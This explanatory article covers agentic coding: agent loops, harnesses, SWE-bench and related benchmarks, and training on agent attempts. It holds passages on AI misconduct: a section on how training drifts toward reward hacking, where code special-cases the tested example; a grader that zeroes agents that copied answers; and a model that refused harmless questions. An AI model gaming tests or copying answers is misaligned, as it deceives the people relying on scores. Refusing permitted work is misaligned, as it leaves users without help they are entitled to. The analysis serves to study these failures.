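# Agentic coding: what it is and how it is measured

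## What makes coding agentic

Agentic coding is the ability of an AI system to carry out a software task over many steps, by acting in a working environment and using the results to choose what to do next. Given a bug report, an agent searches the code, edits files, runs programs, reads the output and repeats these steps until it stops. Language models could write code before they could do this. In single-turn code generation, a model answers a prompt with a block of code, and the exchange ends without the code being run. Researchers test both abilities with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

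These tests all use a few terms from ordinary software work. A project keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every past change. A user who finds a bug files a written report called an issue. A developer who has a fix writes a patch, which specifies the exact lines to add and remove, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers review the pull request and then merge or reject it. Pull requests often include unit tests, short programs that call one piece of the code and check the result. Benchmark builders usually run all this inside a container, an isolated environment with the required software installed, so that every attempt starts from the same state and a bad command does no damage outside the container.

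### One bug, three ways

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses a small bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good test task. The function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. It failed at the line `hit = kern in s` because the variable `kern` had no value yet. Evidently, the function could reach that line without running the one that sets `kern`.

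A developer could paste the function and the error into a chat window and ask for the cause. The model would explain that `kern` gets its value only under a condition that this input does not meet. The developer would have chosen which code the model saw, and the repository would be unchanged.

Or the developer could ask for a corrected function. Suppose the model replies with a version that sets `kern` to an empty string at the top. This fixes the crash but introduces a new fault. In Python every string contains the empty string, so `hit` is now true on a route where it should be false. Nobody learns this until the developer pastes the code in and tries it.

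An agent would receive the issue text and a container holding the whole repository. In an imagined but typical run, it searches for `kernS`, opens the file, runs the example from the issue and gets the same crash. It then makes the same poor edit. This time it reruns the example, prints `hit`, gets `True`, and goes back to set `hit` to false wherever `kern` has no value. It runs the project's existing tests and stops when they pass. A grader (here, whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded) then runs a test that the agent was never given, which checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`.

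| | Question about the code | Function in one reply | Repair by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the information | The developer | The developer | The agent |
| Do the model's actions alter the environment? | No | No, the developer installs the code | Yes |
| Do results come back to the model? | No | Only if the developer reports them | After every action |
| Who decides that the work is finished | The developer | The developer | The agent, subject to the grader |

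Agentic coding helps here mainly because the model gets results back. It made the same mistake in the one-reply and agentic versions, but only the agentic version gave it information it could use to correct the mistake. However, because the agent decides when to stop, it can also skip the rerun and submit the faulty code as finished work.

### The loop, stated formally

Write *x* for the task, *a* for an action and *o* for an observation, meaning whatever the environment sends back. The history at step *t* is

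*h*ₜ = (*x*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁).

The model, treated as a probability distribution π over possible actions, chooses the next action from that history. The environment *E*, which is in some state *s*ₜ, moves to a new state and returns an observation:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *h*ₜ),  (*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ) = *E*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

When the agent stops or runs out of time, the grader assigns a score *G*(*s*_final), most often 0 or 1. Single-turn generation is the special case in which the model takes one action and never gets to use an observation. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) similarly describe a coding agent as a language model in a tool-use loop. The program that runs the loop is the harness, and its design can change what the model is able to do.

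The agent observes only a small part of the state. A repository may hold thousands of files, and the agent knows only about those it has opened or run, so searching well is part of the skill. The score usually depends on the final state alone. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from past GitHub issues, applies the agent's patch and runs tests on the result, so a correct guess gets the same score as a correct fix made after reproducing the crash.

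The *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, defines an agent's trajectory as every command it ran and every response it received. The firm has a second AI system read the trajectories of successful attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and changes the score to zero if the agent copied the answer. It makes this exception to final-state grading because you can't tell from the final state where a solution came from.

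### Planning, tool use and verification

In the loop, an agent can fail at planning, tool use, or verification. Planning is working out what the task requires and in what order to do it. Tool use is issuing commands the harness can carry out and reading their results correctly. Verification is using evidence from the running code to check that a belief or change is right.

An inability to use tools is the easiest gap to spot. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) ran various models with one fixed set of tools and found that some often could not call the tools, so the attempt failed whether or not the model could have fixed the bug. Developers tune their models for some harnesses more than others, so this kind of failure depends partly on how well the model and harness fit together.

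*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the other two, planning and verification, fail separately. The agent had to explain why replies in SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding application, sometimes reached the wrong user. A complete answer needed three observations from the running software: that two contacts could share one reply address, that the same address then led to different users over several replies, and what happened when no contact matched. GPT-5.4 started a database, added two contacts with a shared address, sent four test replies and reported where each one went. It failed the task because it never tried the case with no match. Its tools worked and it had evidence for what it did examine, but its planning was incomplete because it left out that case. Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked verification, since it only read the code and never reproduced the fault.

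Raghavendra and colleagues also had a language model sort the failures of leading agents into four categories. OpenAI's models failed mostly by leaving out part of the answer. Anthropic's Claude models failed most often, in 46% of cases, by giving no runtime evidence. They explained the code on tasks that were explicitly about how it behaves when run. These labels are not fully reliable, because an agent that never planned an experiment will also have no evidence from it, and someone reading only the final answer could attribute the failure to either the missing plan or the missing evidence.

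### HumanEval and the end of single-turn testing

The test that dominated the field's early years measured none of these skills. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval along with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems. In each, the model writes a function from its name, its inputs and a description of what it should do. Unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, check the result. The team wrote the problems by hand because the training data already contained solutions to many published ones.

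The problems were small but not easy in 2021, and results varied enough between problems and models to make the set a useful benchmark. In a single attempt, Codex had a 0.9 probability of writing a correct function to add 1 to every number in a list, but only a 0.005 probability of writing one to reverse a simple scrambling of letters in groups of three. Codex solved 28.8% of the set on the first attempt, while GPT-3, the general model it descended from, solved none.

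Chen and colleagues knew that real programming involves trying things and fixing bugs. Their stand-in for it was repeated sampling. They drew *n* = 200 solutions per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would pass:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over problems,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 100 attempts Codex reached 70.2%. This is a good measure of how often a correct solution lies somewhere in the model's range, but it is a poor imitation of debugging. The hundredth sample draws on nothing from the failure of the first ninety-nine, and the unit tests do the choosing.

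Insufficient testing was the first weakness found. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests eightyfold and retested 26 models. Pass rates fell by as much as 19.3–28.9%, because wrong code had passed the original tests. Two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the stricter ones.

According to *Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, frontier models now score 95% or more on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of 974 short tasks, and most of the remaining errors come from flaws in the datasets. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum, and gives HumanEval as an example. HumanEval has 164 problems, so scores of 95% and 98% differ by about five problems. The standard error of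 that difference, by the usual formula for proportions, is about 2 percentage points, so chance could produce a 3-point gap.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task, and writing a short, well-described function does look like a mastered task. Not every single-turn benchmark is saturated, though. In the *Vibe Coding* review, frontier models still scored around 60% on BigCodeBench, whose problems require calls to many different software libraries. The case for agentic benchmarks is that single-turn problems give the model no repository to search and no result to react to, and writing harder ones would not change that.

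### Exploring a repository without changing it

If the loop is what makes coding agentic, an agent can qualify without writing any code. SWE-Atlas-QnA, the question-answering part of SWE Atlas, is a borderline case. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* describes 124 questions about 11 real repositories, including a mail server and a tool for load-testing websites. For one question, the agent must find the exact sequence of connection attempts the mail server makes when the receiving machine never responds, how long each takes and what appears in the logs. The agent works in a container where it can build and run the software. It may write temporary scripts but must delete them, and an automatic check fails any attempt that leaves the code changed.

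A language model grades the written answer against a list of specific facts, about ten per question. The answer must contain all of them, so one with nine facts out of ten scores the same as one with none. This rule may favour longer answers. Scale Labs found that they tended to succeed more often, and that the top models usually wrote more than 1,200 words.

This only narrowly meets the definition of agentic coding used here. The agent chooses its own actions, changes the environment by starting servers and planting test data, and responds to the results. But it never makes a repair and deals with its effects, so a high score is not evidence that it can edit code safely. The plain question about `kernS` in the chat window does not meet the definition, because the developer did all the investigating.

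Some evidence suggests that exploring a repository helps models answer questions about it. On *SWE-QA-Pro*, a similar benchmark drawn from less familiar repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 13 points higher when it could explore the repository than when it answered directly. But *SWE-QA-Pro* excludes questions that models could answer directly, which explains part of the gap.

In the *SWE Atlas* paper, published in May 2026, the best agent answered 40.8% of the questions in full. By October, Claude Opus 5 had scored 63.2% on the Scale Labs leaderboard, where the top four agents' margins of error overlapped. Some low scores reflect factors other than ability. Claude Fable 5, at 39%, often refused harmless questions because they set off its security filters, and each refusal that ended an attempt counted as a failure.

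The classification matters in practice because Artificial Analysis gives this benchmark a third of the weight in its Coding Agent Index, alongside Terminal-Bench and a benchmark of repository changes. An agent can therefore raise its score on the index by explaining code better, even if the code it writes doesn't improve.

### Who relies on the scores

Developers use figures like these to choose tools. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* compares agents by score, cost per task and running time, so a buyer can judge whether a few extra points are worth the price. AI laboratories use such figures to report progress. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, became standard in announcements of new frontier models.

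Coding benchmarks also inform safety decisions. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track whether its models are approaching dangerous levels of capability. In 2024, one of the risks the framework covered was model autonomy. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of that risk because it considered completing software work unaided a key part of acting autonomously.

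A safety team has more to fear from a benchmark score that is too low than from one that is too high, which is the bigger risk for a buyer. OpenAI gave the example of GPT-4, which solved 2.7% of the tasks in a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Testing only with the early harness would have underestimated the model about tenfold. OpenAI concluded that it had to repeat such tests before, during and after training, because outsiders can make a finished model more capable by building a better harness.

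## How a coding agent plans, uses tools and checks its work

The loop of actions and observations is easiest to understand from a real trajectory. Some of the fullest published trajectories come from SWE-agent, a harness that a Princeton University group released in 2024. The paper *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes several runs with every command and result. In the one below, GPT-4 Turbo repairs pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. The model is long out of date, but newer harnesses still run the same basic loop.

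### A repair in thirteen actions

Pylint can warn about comments that begin with a tag such as `TODO`, and users choose the tags with the `--notes` option. According to the issue, a tag made only of punctuation never triggered the warning. In the example, the user set the option to `"YES,???"`, and pylint reported the comment `# YES: yes` but not `# ???: no`.

The harness first assembled a prompt that described the command line, listed the available commands and required each reply to contain one piece of discussion and one command. The prompt then gave a worked example from a different repository, followed by the issue and some tips. The first tip was to reproduce the bug before trying to fix it, so part of the agent's plan came from the people who wrote the harness.

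The model followed the tip. It created `test.py`, wrote the two comments into it and ran pylint on the file. The harness executed each command in the container and returned the output, along with the name of the open file and the current directory. The pylint output had a warning for `YES` and none for `???`. The model wrote that this confirmed the issue and that the next step was to find the code behind the option.

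The model's first two searches failed. It sent `search_dir "--notes"`, and SWE-agent's search command passed the term to grep, a standard search program, which parsed the two dashes as the start of one of its own options. The model saw an error message followed by a line reporting no matches. Taken alone, that line would suggest that the text appears nowhere in pylint. The model diagnosed the problem correctly and proposed putting the term in quotation marks, but the command already had them, and the model sent it again unchanged. On the third try it dropped the dashes and searched for `notes`. The harness returned 24 matches in 11 files, with nine of the matches in `pylint/checkers/misc.py`.

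The model opened that file, and SWE-agent displayed the first 100 of its 203 lines, the most it shows at once. The model scrolled down, found the code and jumped to line 122, where pylint builds a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. The pattern ended in `\b`, which matches only at the edge of a word, and there is no such edge between `???` and a colon. The model replaced `\b` with `(?=\W|$)`, which matches before any character that can't be part of a word, or at the end of the text. SWE-agent checked the edit for syntax errors, applied it and displayed the new code.

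When the model ran pylint on `test.py` again, both warnings appeared. It deleted the test file and sent the command `submit`. The harness saved the changes to the repository as a patch, which passed the hidden tests.

The agent's patch differs slightly from the pylint maintainers' fix, which accepts only a colon, a space or the end of the text after the tag. With the agent's patch, a comment that starts with four question marks also triggers the `???` warning. Yang and colleagues suspected that the patch might have side effects the tests don't catch. The agent was unlikely to find any, because it tried only the two comments from the issue and never ran pylint's own tests.

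The harness also removed older outputs from the model's prompt during the run. By default, SWE-agent keeps the five most recent outputs in full and replaces each older one with a one-line note of how much it left out. By the time the model read the second pylint result, the first was no longer in its prompt. It could compare the two only because the harness keeps the model's own comments, and an earlier one described the first result.

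In another successful run, on the web library requests, the agent wrote its reproduction script only after editing the code. The script worked, but the agent had never seen it fail, so its success was weaker evidence that the edit had fixed anything. A third run, on SymPy, produced no patch. The agent reproduced the fault, guessed at several file names, found the right class and then scrolled through hundreds of lines until it spent its $4 budget. This was a common pattern. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed ones that ended within budget averaged 21, and Yang and colleagues doubted that a bigger budget would help much.

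### Commands designed for a model

Human programmers use editors with search, line numbers and error highlighting, and Yang and colleagues thought a language model might also do better with commands that suit it than with a plain Linux shell. To test this, they built SWE-agent and changed its interface one part at a time while keeping the model fixed. They ran these tests on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained bug fixes.

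| Version of the interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All old outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
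| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Plain shell, without one | 7.3% |

The edit command made the largest difference. In a plain shell, the model had to rewrite a whole file or use a find-and-replace program, and neither displayed the result. The syntax check helped because bad edits tended to lead to more bad edits. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance dropped to 57.2%.

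More surprisingly, showing search matches one at a time, as many editors do, was worse than providing no search command. The agent stepped through every match until it ran out of money or context. An interface that is convenient for people can evidently be a bad one for a model that keeps going when a person would give up.

Each percentage point represents only three tasks. Six repeats of the full version scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so most of the drops are larger than ordinary variation between runs, though the drop for the worked example isn't much larger. The experiment used only the model for which the team had designed the interface.

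Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo solved far more of the full SWE-bench when it worked as an agent. It solved 1.3% when a retrieval program picked the files and the model wrote a patch in one reply, and 12.5% with SWE-agent, which let it look around the code and react to what it found. At that time, though, the model needed carefully simplified actions to do this well.

A year later, the same group decided that most of the special interface was unnecessary. Their newer harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a shell. The project's page, *mini-swe-agent*, describes a core of about 100 lines of Python that solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified. This shows that a strong model can repair bugs without an editor made for it, though it isn't a controlled comparison with 2024 because the models and tasks are different. The SWE-bench leaderboard now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare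 models on equal terms.

The harness still matters on larger jobs. *LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on tasks that are each made up of many dependent pieces of work. The model completed 13.4% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 4.5% in mini-SWE-agent.

### A pipeline with no agent

Two months after SWE-agent appeared, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned in *Agentless* whether fixing these bugs required an agent. They argued that models of the time used tools clumsily and made poor decisions when they had many options, and that early mistakes spoiled later steps. In their system, also called Agentless, an ordinary program calls the model in a fixed order, so the model never chooses the next step.

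The program starts by locating the bug. It gives the model the issue and an outline of the repository's files, has it pick the files that look suspicious, and adds candidates from a text-similarity search. For the top three files, the model gets only the class and function headings and picks the relevant ones. It then reads their code and picks the places to edit. The program runs this last step four times because the later steps will fail if the location is wrong.

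Next comes repair. For each of the four sets of locations, the model writes ten patches, which makes 40 in all.

To choose among the candidate patches, the program has the model write tests that should reproduce the bug. It runs these tests on the original code and, of those that reproduce the bug, keeps the one the model wrote most often. It also runs the project's existing tests on every patch. It keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests and, where possible, pass the new test. From these, it selects the patch that the model produced most often, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

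Agentless with GPT-4o solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53 per task and used more than six times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Some commercial systems scored higher, up to 43%, but no open-source agent did.

Agentless chose the best of 40 patches, while SWE-agent submitted the result of a single run, so Agentless's higher score doesn't show that agency was doing harm. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times with GPT-4, at least one run succeeded on 32.7% of the tasks, about the same as Agentless's score. That figure isn't a fair score either, because it assumes a perfect way to pick the successful run. Still, it suggests that much of Agentless's advantage could have come from sampling and selection, which an agent could also use.

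The better-supported conclusion is that small, self-contained bugs with a decent description didn't need a model that could choose its own actions. A fixed sequence of steps was enough for a third of them, at a time when models often went astray if they could choose freely. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that if every patch fails validation, a fixed pipeline can't go back and look for the bug elsewhere. It also can't take on a job its designers didn't foresee, such as starting a server to see why replies go to the wrong user.

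Even so, Agentless stayed in use for a long time. OpenAI used it to report coding results for GPT-4o and o1. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a study of how to train general reasoning models, kept a shortened version that finds the right files and then goes straight to writing patches, which let the training focus on one skill. Other designs fall in between. RepairAgent, which *SWE-MILE* (2026) includes in a survey of harnesses, lets the model choose its actions but limits the tools it can use at each stage. The survey treats tools and workflow as largely separate choices, which seems right, since mini-SWE-agent has the simplest possible tools and the freest possible workflow.

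### Plans and tests that the agent writes

In the pylint run, the plan existed only as sentences in the model's replies. Some newer harnesses give the plan a fixed place. Codex has an `update_plan` tool that the model uses to record and revise its task list. Terminus 2, the reference harness for Terminal-Bench, requires a plan in every reply.

Written plans let researchers check whether the agent understood the job. For each task, Li and colleagues worked out from the original code which pieces depended on which others, then compared this with the plans that agents recorded. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 when a plan has every dependency and no false ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.71 and Codex 0.67, against 0.27 for mini-SWE-agent. Some of the apparent errors in the plans may come from the benchmark, because Li and colleagues say their method misses some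 real dependencies, and an agent that correctly listed one would lose marks for it.

Agents also write their own tests. SWE-agent most often began by creating a file, adding code that reproduced the bug and running it, as it did in 156 of its 286 successful runs on the full SWE-bench. Such a test is useful only if a correct fix passes it. In Agentless, the model produced a test that reproduced the reported fault for 213 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, but only 94 of those tests passed when Xia and colleagues applied the known correct fix.

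More than half of the tests would have rejected the right answer. Xia and colleagues attribute some of this to issues that don't say enough about the correct behaviour. Their pipeline ran the project's own tests first and ignored the new test if no patch passed it. An agent working alone has to decide for itself whether to trust a test, and it may keep editing good code to satisfy a bad one. GPT-4o wrote these tests in 2024, so current models probably do better. On big jobs, though, Li and colleagues found that every harness they tried still produced far fewer tests than the projects' own developers had.

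### When the context fills up

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to send the whole history each time. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how OpenAI's Codex harness does this. Codex first sends the model instructions, the list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. If the model replies with a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt and sends everything again. The turn ends when the model replies with an ordinary message instead.

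The amount of text grows quickly. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *m*, then over *T* calls the model receives

*Tp* + *mT*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens.

In a run with *p* = 10,000, *m* = 2,000 and *T* = 100, the model receives 10.9 million tokens, although only 208,000 of them are new. Providers avoid most of the repeated work with prompt caching, which reuses earlier computation as long as the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one.

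This puts caching in conflict with SWE-agent's way of saving space. Each time SWE-agent shortens an old output, it changes the middle of the prompt, and the cache can't be used from that point on. In 2024 shortening was still worthwhile, since keeping the full history cut the score from 18% to 15%. Codex avoids changing earlier text where it can. For example, it reports a new working directory by adding a message at the end. According to *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, that harness only appends, so the prompt and the trajectory are practically the same.

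Every model has a context window, the most text it can handle in one call, and a long run will eventually fill it, even with caching. Codex then compacts the history, replacing it with something shorter. In an early version, the user had to request this, and the model wrote a summary. Codex now does this automatically past a set length, and OpenAI's server returns an encrypted item that stands in for the old conversation. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), Codex asks for a plain-text summary when it uses models from other providers. In both cases, it also keeps about 20,000 tokens of recent material.

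After compaction, the agent can reread a file, but it loses its reasons for rejecting an approach unless the summary includes them. Compaction also makes trajectories harder to study. When the summary is encrypted, nobody outside OpenAI can tell exactly what information the model had when it made a later decision.

### Dividing the work among agents

Another way to save context is to give parts of the job to separate agents. Claude Code has a feature called dynamic workflows that starts workers for particular tasks, each with a smaller history. The main difficulty is that when the workers return, one may have broken something another had finished. Li and colleagues counted an average of 0.36 such breakages per run with dynamic workflows, compared with 0.13 when Claude Code worked towards a goal in a single session. The version with workers also completed more tasks, so more finished work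 could be broken.

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the work more strictly in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*. Their system, Arbor, improves research code such as a training program. One long-lived coordinator keeps a tree of ideas, and short-lived executors each try one idea in a separate copy of the code. Each executor reports its score and what it learned, and the coordinator records this in the tree, even when the attempt fails. Arbor adopts a change only if it also improves the result on a test that executors can't use while experimenting.

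Across six tasks, Arbor's average relative improvement was more than 2.5 times that of Codex and Claude Code with the same budget. Jin and colleagues' experiments with parts removed suggest that this advantage comes from the tree and the lessons it passes on, rather than from the number of agents. A single agent could keep both. The tasks also suit the method unusually well because each idea gets a numerical score and most ideas can be tested separately, which is true of few ordinary programming jobs.

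### Four current harnesses

| Harness | How the model acts | Help with planning | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | File edits, shell commands and other tools | A goal that it checks after each turn, and optional workers | Everyday development |
| Codex | Shell commands, web search and tools the user adds | A task-list tool and an optional lasting goal | Everyday development |
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands only | None | Comparing models |
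| Terminus 2 | Keystrokes in a live terminal | A plan in every reply | Comparing models on Terminal-Bench |

The two research harnesses differ in how the model uses the terminal. In SWE-agent, the model could only run a command and wait for the output, so it was instructed not to start interactive programs such as text editors. Terminus 2 sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open, so the model can use these programs. The model's replies in Terminus 2 also contain an analysis of the last output and a field for whether the task is complete.

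A score from a research harness is better evidence of what the model can do, while a score from a product is better evidence of what a customer would get. But even a bare shell favours models whose training included a lot of shell work.

### Training on attempts

A model learns to plan, use tools and check its work mainly by attempting tasks. To train it this way, developers need thousands of containers, each with a task, the software to run it and usually some tests. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) presents Harbor, a package released to meet this need. Harbor runs agents in large numbers of cloud containers, and developers can use the attempts for evaluation or training.

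There are two main ways to learn from an attempt. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate existing trajectories, often ones from a stronger model called the teacher. In the notation of the previous section, training lowers

−Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ),

which is small when the model gives high probability to each action that the teacher took. Developers often run the tests first and keep only the trajectories that pass.

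In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the tests supply a reward, usually 1 for passing and 0 for failing. A common method compares several attempts at the same task. If two out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the passing attempts a weight of 0.75 and the failing ones a weight of −0.25, so training makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing ones less likely. Every action in an attempt gets the same weight, so if the pylint run had been a training attempt, the useless second search would have been weighted the same as the repair.

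*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually open account of the supervised method. Most developers of leading models don't disclose their training data, but this group at Nvidia published most of theirs. They started with Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which could do almost nothing in a terminal.

About 226,000 of the team's training trajectories came from existing collections of mathematics, coding and bug-fixing problems, which the team reworded as terminal tasks. For another 264,000, a language model invented new tasks. Some adapted known problems, and others combined basic skills, typically three to five, such as reading files and checking passwords. Building a container for each task would have been slow, so the team used nine ready-made ones, one for each subject area. DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher model,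 worked through the tasks in Terminus 2. To limit contamination, the team removed any task that shared a run of 14 words with Terminal-Bench 2.0.

After training, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 2.5% to 13.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 4.0% to 20.2% for the middle-sized model, and from 3.4% to 27.4% for the largest. That model outscored a 480-billion-parameter coding model from the same Qwen family, but not the teacher model, which scored 38.2%. The largest model improved from 5.0% to 31.7% on software engineering tasks but still solved none of the mathematics or scientific computing tasks.

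Pi and colleagues also tested the usual practice of keeping only successful attempts and found that it made results worse. On the invented tasks, the smallest model scored 12.4% after training on all attempts and 5.1% after training only on those that passed their tests. The team suggests that a model can learn from the errors and recoveries in failed attempts. That may be right, but the filter also removed about two-thirds of the data, and they report no run on an unfiltered sample of the same size. The tests, which a language model wrote, may also be part of the problem. The model had a known solution to work from for some of the adapted problems, but the team produced no reference solutions for the finished tasks, which could have shown whether the tests accept correct work. If the tests were similar to those in Agentless, the filter would have discarded many correct attempts.

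### Why a model can learn to satisfy the tests alone

Even correct tests check only certain inputs. For the `kernS` bug from the previous section, the hidden test used the same expression as the issue, so a patch that recognised that one expression and returned the right answer would pass without repairing the function. It would earn a reward of 1, the same as a real repair, so the reward would not lead training to favour the repair.

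Training can actively favour the shortcut if it passes more often. Suppose that a model repairs the cause with probability *p*ᵣ and writes code for the example with probability *p*ₑ, and that these approaches pass the tests at rates *q*ᵣ and *q*ₑ. If developers keep the passing attempts and the model learns to imitate them perfectly, the new odds are

*p*ₑ′ / *p*ᵣ′ = (*p*ₑ / *p*ᵣ) × (*q*ₑ / *q*ᵣ).

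Suppose the shortcut starts at 10% of attempts and passes 90% of the time, while an honest repair, which is harder to get right, passes 30% of the time. Because the shortcut passes three times as often, its odds against an honest repair triple with each round of training. Its share of attempts goes from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would think the model was getting better at repairing bugs. Reinforcement learning uses a different calculation but relies on the same information, so it can shift the model toward the shortcut in the same way.

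Reward hacking can begin this way in training even if the tests' only flaw is that they are incomplete. Hiding the tests from the model doesn't prevent it if they reuse the example in the issue. Testing inputs that the issue doesn't mention helps because it lowers *q*ₑ. Once *q*ₑ falls below *q*ᵣ, the same training makes honest repairs more common.

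## Making test tasks from past code changes: SWE-bench and its successors

Tasks for grading and training agents are slow to write by hand, but open-source projects have been producing something close to them for years. When a developer fixes a reported bug and adds a test for it, the project's history contains a problem, a working solution and a way to check other solutions. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this record into a benchmark. Most later tests of repository repair follow the same procedure with a step or two changed.

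### From a pull request to a task

Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 repositories from among the most downloaded Python packages, since popular projects tend to have good tests and clear rules for contributors. Together they had 93,139 pull requests. A script kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that referred to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24", and that changed at least one test file.

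For each of these pull requests, the script restored the repository to its state just before the pull request and split its changes by file name. Changes to test files became the test patch, which the agent never sees. The remaining changes became the reference solution, or gold patch. The agent's instructions are the issue text as it stood before the developer's first commit on the fix, so that later discussion can't give the solution away.

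A repository includes its own history, so restoring the files does not remove the fix from a copy made later. When the research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes everything in the history that came after the issue.

The last filter required running the code. The team set up an environment by hand for each release of each project, ran the new tests on the old code, applied the gold patch and ran them again. Tests that went from failing to passing are called fail-to-pass, and tests that passed both times are called pass-to-pass. A task needed at least one fail-to-pass test. The team also dropped tasks whose tests called a function or class created by the gold patch, because nobody could guess its name from the issue.

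In the end, 2,294 tasks remained, about 2.5% of the pull requests. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 850 of the tasks. In the median task, the issue is 140 words long and the repository has almost 1,900 files, but the gold patch changes only about 15 lines in one function. One fail-to-pass test checks the repair, and 51 pass-to-pass tests check that other code still works.

### One task, passed and failed

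The agent gets the issue and the old code, and works until it stops. The grader then takes a clean copy of the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If *F* is the set of fail-to-pass tests and *P* the set of pass-to-pass tests, the score is

*G* = 1 if every test in *F* ∪ *P* passes, and 0 otherwise.

Patches get no partial credit. A patch that can't be applied scores 0, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure.

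One task comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. Astropy can read tables in the format of a plotting program called QDP, but it recognised QDP's commands only in capitals. A file that began `read serr 1 2` crashed it, although QDP itself accepts such a file. The fault was in a regular expression that contained `READ [TS]ERR`.

The maintainers' patch made the whole expression case-insensitive. It also made `no` mark a missing value, just as `NO` did. Without this second change, Astropy would have accepted `no` as data and then failed when trying to read it as a number. The patch passes the one fail-to-pass test, `test_roundtrip[True]`, and all eight pass-to-pass tests, so it scores 1.

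Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, replaced `READ [TS]ERR` with `read [ts]err`. Astropy then recognised the lowercase command in the issue but not the uppercase commands in existing files. The patch failed the new test and broke tests that had previously passed, so it scored 0. If the grader had tried only the file from the issue, the patch would probably have passed. Claude 2 had no way to discover the mistake because it wrote its patch in a single reply and couldn't run anything.

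Without the pass-to-pass tests, Claude 2's score would have been almost a quarter higher in a run where Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files. In that run, 110 of its patches resolved the issue, and another 26 passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something else. However, the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still score 1.

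### The scores of 2023

In the first evaluation, a search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote a patch from them in one reply rather than working as an agent. Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the issues.

Much of the difficulty was finding the code to change. In almost half of the tasks, the search returned none of the files that needed editing. Claude 2's score rose to 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the right files, and to 5.9% when they also cut those files down to the lines around the fix. It still failed over 90% of the tasks, so writing a correct fix was hard for it too. By August 2024, agents could search for the code themselves, and the best of them solved 20% of the tasks.

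### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI suspected that some of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they are missing something. The hidden test requires the function to give a warning with specific wording, including the version in which the setting will be removed. The maintainers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent does not see.

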